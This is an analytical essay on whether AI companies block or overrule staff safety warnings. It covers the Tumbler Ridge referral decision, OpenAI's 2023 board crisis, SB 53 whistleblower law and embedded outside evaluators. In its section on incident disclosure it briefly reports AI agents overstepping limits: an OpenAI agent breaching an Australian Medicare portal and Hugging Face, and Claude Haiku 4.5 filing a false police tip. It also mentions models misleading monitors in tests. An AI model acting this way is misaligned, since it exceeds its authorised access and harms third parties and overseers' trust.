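An engineer at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. He objected to how a customer would use the technology, not to a flaw in a model. But his dispute may have a clearer ending than the OpenAI cases, because a tribunal can examine both sides' evidence, which no outsider has done in those cases.

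OpenAI has given a reason unconnected with safety in every one of its disputes. A large company will inevitably dismiss some people who happen to have raised safety objections, and those dismissals may look suspicious even if the objections played no part. Suppose a developer that never retaliates has 5,000 employees and dismisses 5% of them each year. If 4% of staff have raised a serious safety objection, about ten of the 250 people it dismisses will have done so. A dismissal rate well above 5% among the 200 who had objected would be evidence of retaliation. Only OpenAI has the records needed to calculate its actual rate.

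### The public resignations of 2026

People who resign publicly have usually stopped believing they can change the company from inside. The reporting channels may have failed, or the person may just as easily have wanted something no channel could provide. Their account of what they tried before resigning is the best guide to which explanation is right.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly in a single week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his farewell letter that he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but he did not describe any particular warning being rejected. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.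 She wrote in the New York Times that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, which sounds more like a sense that speaking up was futile than a fear of doing so.

The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's in September. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

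Coxon's quoted criticisms are of the AI race itself, not of Anthropic mishandling a report, so a compliance officer could not have done much with them. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he had lost faith in the company's strategy, but it is weak evidence of whether he would have trusted its hotline enough to report a skipped test there. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and kept building strong safeguards (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*).

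His colleagues' reaction may be better evidence about whether staff are afraid to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both still worked at Anthropic. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. By October, researchers were openly leading what Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) calls a rebellion inside their companies.

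Staff would not behave like this if they expected to lose their jobs for any criticism. But Hubinger and Marks are senior, it is hard to punish one signatory among 1,300, and Anthropic's chief executive has said that he expects something to go wrong with somebody's AI system. It takes less courage to agree with him in public that AI is dangerous than to tell him, a week before a planned release, that the model is not ready.

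## Whether warnings are blocked or heard and overruled

Suppose an employee tells the chief executive a week before a launch that the model isn't ready, and he releases it anyway. He may have misjudged the warning, worried more about a rival's launch, or been right, but a better hotline would only have given him the same warning. If the employee's manager had never passed the warning on, a second reporting route might have stopped the launch.

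The tribal knowledge paradox concerns warnings that get lost before they reach leaders. When leaders hear a warning and overrule it, any fault lies in their incentives, their judgement or their power to decide alone. A company that confuses the two problems could spend years improving its reporting system without changing what its leaders decide.

The chance that a warning changes a decision is the chance that it reaches leaders multiplied by the chance that they then act on it. In the earlier example, 41% of warnings reached the top through four levels of managers, and 59% did once the company added an independent route. If leaders act on one in ten warnings they receive, the extra route raises the share that change a decision from 4.1% to 5.9%. Persuading leaders to act on three in ten, without adding the route, would raise it to 12.3%. But if leaders already act on nine in ten, the extra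 route raises the share from 37% to 53%, and improving the channels would help more than persuading leaders.

Staff who see leaders overrule good warnings may stop sending them. Leaders at one level can also overrule a warning that then never reaches the next level, as happened before the Challenger launch. Classifying a case therefore requires establishing who knew what, when they knew it, and who decided.

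### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The best-known case at a frontier developer involved warnings about a user rather than a model. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the posts pointed to possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police.

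OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. A spokeswoman later told the newspaper that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met the company's criteria for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it missed her, and the company found the new account only after her name became public.

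On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see in June. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who poses an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

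In April Altman wrote to a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

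OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it does books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, November 2026). It also argues that it has no special duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). The court had not ruled on these arguments by 8 December.

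The two sides also dispute what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. By OpenAI's count, reported by Bot Mutiny, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs quote conversations in which it allegedly helped her plan. OpenAI fought to keep the chat logs secret, but a judge ordered the release of most of them on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may help a lot in deciding whether OpenAI is liable, but they are little help in determining what happened to its own staff's warning.

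### Who decided not to call the police

Everyone agrees that OpenAI considered a referral and made none. They disagree about who made the decision.

| Account, all from 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|
| People familiar with the matter, to The Wall Street Journal, February | OpenAI leaders, after some staff urged them to alert the police |
| O’Leary, for OpenAI, February | The company, after human review; she names nobody |
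| Quiroz-Gutierrez, summarising the newspaper's report, April | The dozen staff who debated it |
| People present at the shooting, in their complaints, 2 September | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, in reply | Not Lehane; he names nobody else |
| The province of British Columbia, 21 September | Altman and other leaders |

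The difference between the first and third rows matters because it determines whether leaders overruled a warning. They did if some of the staff brought them a recommendation and they turned it down. If the staff argued it out and settled on a ban themselves, the episode was ordinary discussion that reached a bad result. But the third row is probably a loose summary, because Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the newspaper for the debate, and the newspaper had attributed the decision to leaders.

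The province's version isn't independent either. Its claim that Altman and others overruled the safety team relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). A reader who saw the claim in a newspaper, a lawsuit and a dozen articles about the lawsuit might think many people had confirmed it, when it may have come from the same few whistleblowers each time.

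The people who sued on 2 September go further than the newspaper did, alleging that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but that Lehane's department, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the team. One complaint alleges Lehane's role in the decision "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but can't yet prove.

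Kwon told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part. His denial is specific, and the company would look very bad if documents contradicted it, but it leaves open who made the decision. *Suspect in Tumbler Ridge school shooting described violent scenarios to ChatGPT* had put that question to OpenAI soon after the attack.

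In court papers that became public in December, the plaintiffs allege that executives reviewed the internal flag and declined to warn Canadian officials, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) mentions two recommendations to refer the account, both rejected. These are also allegations, but if they are true, someone senior heard the warning twice.

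The evidence so far suggests that some leaders heard the warning and overruled it. It is much less certain whether Altman, the chief executive, was one of them. If somebody in Kwon's part of the company made the decision alone, the warning would have been overruled at that level and would never have reached him. His apology doesn't settle this, since he would have had reason to apologise for the company whether or not he knew about the account in June. A dated message showing the recommendation, who received it and why it was rejected would answer the question, and the plaintiffs may be able to obtain one if their cases go ahead.

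### Whether the decision was unreasonable

Leaders are sometimes right to overrule a warning. OpenAI said it weighs users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family against the risk of violence. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones (2026) that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms".

A rough calculation shows why. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users. Suppose 800 of them, or one in a million, are planning serious violence. If an automated system flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else, it will flag 720 dangerous users and about 80,000 harmless ones. Suppose human reviewers then keep 80% of the dangerous cases and only 1% of the harmless ones. The police would receive 1,376 referrals, 58% of them about harmless people. Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented, but any company screening so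 many people for something so rare will face the same difficulty.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker defence of this decision. The automated filter had already flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and the account had then alarmed some of the people who reviewed it, so it was much more likely to be a real threat than an average flagged account.

OpenAI later changed its criteria, which suggests that the June disagreement was partly about the rule. An employee could have been sure that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and still have lost the argument, if the rule required signs of imminent planning and the chats contained none. To win, she would have had to persuade the company that its threshold was wrong. Argyris called questioning a rule in this way double-loop learning, and he thought organisations were bad at it. OpenAI's current policy for safety concerns might not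 have helped her, since its reviewers only ask whether the right people decided with enough information.

The company did learn enough to loosen its criteria, though it is unclear when. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working on them with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months" before her letter, so the work may have started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by the time of the shooting, applying them to recent borderline cases could have turned up the June account. A company that changes a threshold has good reason to review the cases it narrowly turned down under the old one, especially those that divided its staff.

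The decision also kept information from the people best placed to use it. Local police had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. In 2023 they went there after she started a fire while taking hallucinogenic mushrooms. At some point they confiscated guns from the house, but the family later got them back. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this when they read her chats, and the police had never seen the chats. As at Oak Ridge, each side lacked information it needed to judge the danger. The information about her chats seems to have circulated well enough inside OpenAI, but it did not leave the company.

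Mother Jones concluded that it was difficult to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already had plenty of warning signs, and the guns they had confiscated were not the ones she used. This uncertainty limits what the case can prove about consequences, although the burden of a report to the police would still have been small compared with what was at stake.

The plaintiffs say OpenAI put its reputation first. An unnamed source in Canadian law enforcement similarly told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. Another unnamed source, who had direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, said its safety leaders took preventing harm very seriously. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond more generally that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the company. His criticism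 doesn't depend on a cover-up, and it fits the case better than the tribal knowledge paradox does. If he is right, the remedy is to let someone with less at stake make the decision.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

Warnings need to reach the board as well as executives, because a board can't oversee a chief executive if most of what it knows about the company comes from him. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

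Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. More seriously for safety, she said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

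Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gave two examples in her 2025 biography of Altman. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board that reviewed releases for OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. One of OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee on the way out of a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

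Of the publicly documented cases at AI companies, this is about the closest to Bertain's factory. Someone on the staff knew that the company had skipped a safety step, but the people responsible for oversight learned of it through a chance conversation. Formal reports to the directors went through the executives whom the directors were supposed to oversee.

Toner said that two of those executives also brought screenshots and documents to the board in October 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman, alleging "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email, because he feared that it would leak. He had been thinking about Altman's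 removal for at least a year.

One of the disputes Hagey describes was about safety review. Altman told Murati that the legal department thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the joint safety board. She checked with Kwon, who oversaw the lawyers, and he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

Sutskever's testimony also weakens the case against Altman in one respect, because he acknowledged relying on Murati's word for some claims without checking with the other people involved. Two colleagues who distrust their boss can make each other more certain without either learning anything new. Secrecy made this harder to avoid, since he could hardly check the claims without alerting people who might tell Altman.

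Altman disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, two of the directors who joined after the crisis, replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months, which implied that there had been little to tell the board. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new directors, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. OpenAI said the firm also concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the report.

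The firm's conclusion is compatible with most of what Toner said. A director can stop believing what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews without thinking any particular product is dangerous. The episode therefore supports the paradox's claims about knowledge and structure, but it offers little support for the claim about consequences, because no account shows that the India test hurt anyone or that the directors would have cancelled it.

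Once the directors had the information, they acted on it and removed Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Many employees no doubt thought the board had made a terrible mistake, and the directors had explained very little to them. The employees also had money at stake, because a sale of staff shares was coming up. Whatever their reasons, the board had much less power to remove the chief executive in practice than it had formally, and a better flow of information could not have fixed that.

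An internal audit team that answered to the board might still have prevented the crisis from building up, since it could have checked in an afternoon whether the joint safety board had approved three additions or one. But Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture such a team. An auditor at OpenAI in 2022 would have had to keep the confidence of a chief executive whom most of the staff later supported.

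### Employees who think executives are out of touch

Two and a half years after Toner's interview, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were making a related complaint about executives themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models were safe to sell. Some wanted to keep them inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

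"Out of touch" could mean that executives don't know what the researchers know, which would be the paradox, or that they know it and are less worried by it. The companies' leaders know about the general problem, because they have discussed the risks in public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay about pacing it. But they might not know how often a particular model misled its monitors in tests last month, and hierarchies tend to lose that kind of detail.

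The companies' replies don't settle this either, because they are about what the companies will do, not whether executives have heard what their researchers are saying. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. That delay is more useful evidence because the company has already done it, but it doesn't show who asked for it.

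Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and Mills presumably knows who they are. But some were outside both companies, and readers don't know how many still work at either one or how many made the complaint about executives. It could have been three. People who talk to reporters about internal debates are also likely to be on the losing side. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody can ask them whether they told an executive and what the executive said.

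The debates are some evidence that warnings are not being blocked. If employees at both companies are arguing over whether to release or even train new models, the subject is plainly not taboo. The models were also still unreleased when the employees spoke, so the decision they fear had not yet happened. If a company does release one, it should become easier to tell whether warnings were blocked or heard and overruled, because the people who approve the release will have to show which test results they had seen and why they thought those results were good enough.

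### Slow disclosure of the agent incidents

The clearest delays of 2026 were in telling outsiders about incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found and reported it about two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

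To tell whether either delay happened because managers kept quiet about what staff knew, one would need to know when somebody at the company first noticed the problem, when they understood what they had seen, when a person with authority to disclose it found out, and when the company told the authorities. Suppose a breach began on 10 June and the company reported it to the government on 10 September. If monitoring staff discovered it on 3 September, the warning took a week to reach the government, and the other 12 weeks were a failure of detection. If they discovered it on 12 June and told an executive the next day, she didn't disclose it for about three months. If they instead told a manager who never passed it on, the warning was blocked.

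At least part of the delay over the false tip occurred because Anthropic's staff had not yet found it, so a stronger whistleblowing policy would have made no difference during those weeks. The company published an account of that incident and others on 9 October, after investigating how its models had behaved in evaluations and internal use.

The Medicare dates show that Australia waited about three months, but not when anyone at OpenAI knew. An employee may have raised the alarm in June, or nobody may have noticed until late in the summer. There is no documented case of a manager blocking a warning from staff, and it would be wrong to assume one. An OpenAI team did notice related activity before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have silenced that team.

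OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by adding two dates to its account of each incident: the day an employee first noticed it and the day a responsible executive learned of it. Publishing these dates would not help an attacker. If both fell in September, the Australians would have good reason to complain about OpenAI's monitoring and little reason to suspect a cover-up. If both fell in June, they would be complaining about a decision someone at the company made.

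## Whether law and outside evaluators open another route

Those dates would have to come from the company, which worries campaigners such as Karl Koch. They think no reporting channel that management owns can be enough, because the people who run it can close any report that embarrasses them. A second internal channel doesn't help if the same people receive the reports from both, as happens with OpenAI's hotline and its Compliance team. An employee with a complaint about executives needs someone who can listen without the executives' permission and whom the executives can't dismiss.

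The main candidates for an outside route are laws that protect staff who go to the authorities, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. Outsiders often lack context, as the developers can point out, but an outside route could be useful even if few people took it. A compliance officer who knows that a report might reappear at the attorney general's office has a reason to read it carefully the first time.

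### Whom California's law protects

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The whistleblower section, in force from January 2026 according to FindLaw, gives full protection only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

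The whistleblower protections in California's AI law clearly cover somebody who tests models for biological weapons skills, but may not cover a researcher who trains models and happens to notice something odd. This is a serious weakness if the tribal knowledge paradox is right, because the person who knows about a problem is often not the person whose job is to look for it. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people covered. Luskin (2025) also thinks the protections fall short, but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

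A covered employee may report either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

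She may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include the press or outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not have protected what OpenAI's three dismissed researchers told METR. The developers regard posting in a general chat channel as the normal way to raise a worry, but such a post may not count either if nobody in the channel has the necessary authority.

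### A concern the law protects and one it does not

The engineer whose company skipped a biological weapons test before a launch has a good case. SB 53 requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework requires the test, skipping it breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If running such tests is part of her job, the engineer can report the breach to her manager or directly to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, which would be hard without the test.

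Her position is weaker if the framework lets executives choose the tests. She would then have to argue that the launch posed a specific and substantial danger, and a missing test mostly shows that the company does not know how dangerous the launch was.

The section on catastrophic risk would not help an employee in the position of the OpenAI staff who wanted to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and about two dozen others were injured. Even if every injury was serious, that is below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. ChatGPT had not escaped anyone's control. An employee who phoned the Canadian police herself would also have been calling an authority that isn't on the law's list. Ryan Beiermeister raised objections to erotica and concerns about child safety at OpenAI, but these do not fit the definition of catastrophic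 risk either.

Employees who fall outside the definition of a covered employee still have some protection under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

| Who reports | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for critical safety risks | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 protects her |
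| Any other employee | Section 1102.5 protects her | Neither law protects her |

The 2024 Right to Warn letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, although many AI risks are not yet regulated. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, but it does not extend this protection to other employees.

### What large developers must provide

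SB 53 also regulates the internal channel. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must send each reporter a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. It must also notify every covered employee of these rights, either by posting a notice or in writing once a year.

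The monthly updates required by SB 53 would be better for a covered employee at OpenAI than the company's published policy, which sets no deadlines for updates on a safety concern. But a monthly update would still have reached the engineer after the launch, which was ten days away. SB 53 also does not require a company to delay a release while it investigates a report.

The rules on proof may matter more. OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who must prove that a bad review was retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing one would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins,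 the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

Even an imperfect right like this could change what people do. The engineer in the earlier calculation kept quiet because she expected to gain 20 and lose 25 by speaking, and 20 of that expected loss came from a 5% chance of losing 400. If the law gave her an even chance of recovering the 400 in full, her expected loss would fall to 15 and she would speak. Any chance above one in four would be enough. But she would need to know that the law covers her, and if she had to pay a lawyer to find out, she might reasonably not bother.

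### Federal and European law

Federal securities law can disadvantage people who report to their company first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

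A worker who reports only internally must therefore rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers listed companies and some firms connected to them. She has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can recover her lost pay, whereas Dodd-Frank would let her go straight to court and claim twice that amount. If her developer has not listed its shares, she may not be protected by either law. These laws cover a safety concern only if it also involves something like misleading investors, for instance by telling them that a model had passed a test nobody ran. In such a case, it is safest to tell the SEC before the company, which is the opposite of what developers ask of their staff.

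Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, but Congress has not enacted it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover internal reports and has no 50-person threshold. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute could leave staff in California with less protection than they have now.

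Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU's whistleblowing directive covers breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. An employer that punishes someone who reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't cover lawful dangers, but the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. The directive will probably do little for most engineers in San Francisco, because their employment falls under Californian law.

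The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported. Whistleblowers can't report a breach of those duties until they begin. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more at a company like OpenAI, began in August 2025.

No employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have relied on SB 53 or the European protection. This is weak evidence that employees aren't using these protections, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Those totals will be hard to interpret for the same reasons internal counts are, but they will be the first figures on AI staff's safety reports to come from a source other than a developer.

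### How embedded evaluators work

A law helps only after an employee has decided to speak. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, might find the problem without her. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for using them. Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model would have come too late to catch the break-in. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't judge from the model alone.

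In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators this kind of access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

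Altman made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this makes it closer to a contractor than a check on the company.

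The terms of embedded evaluation pilots differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each set out the terms of their own pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
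| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| What evaluators may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether conclusions depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions |
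| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Nothing from staff conversations without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a severe limit because the Hugging Face incident involved models still in development.

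Transluce's direct access to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could nevertheless help internal reporting more than the rest of Transluce's terms. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Under OpenAI's own policy, a safety concern reaches the committee only if somebody lower down escalates it, so OpenAI's employees lack the direct route to the directors that Transluce has within its narrow subject.

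### Whether staff can talk to the evaluators

An OpenAI employee would take a risk by telling an outside evaluator what she cannot tell her manager. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI might therefore learn that an engineer with a complaint about an executive had gone to Apollo before she had explained the problem. The company's anonymous hotline would be safer for her.

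Apollo also cannot publish what an approved employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over evidence that only staff can provide.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack. The assessors therefore can't see the place where, according to the developers, staff raise most of their concerns. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved, that no standards exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

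The opposite worry is that staff would say less if outsiders could read everything. An engineer who knows that METR may see her message might phone a colleague instead, and the company would lose the written record as well as the candour. Nobody has measured this, but a company could check by comparing how often staff criticise test results in writing before and after evaluators arrive.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October has probably done more to discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators than any evaluator's presence has done to encourage them. Whoever is right about the reasons, a colleague deciding how much to tell Apollo will know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute about what they shared with outsiders.

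### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative results so far come from METR's work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. Most of this took place before Anthropic announced its embedded programme. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

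METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of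 1.97.

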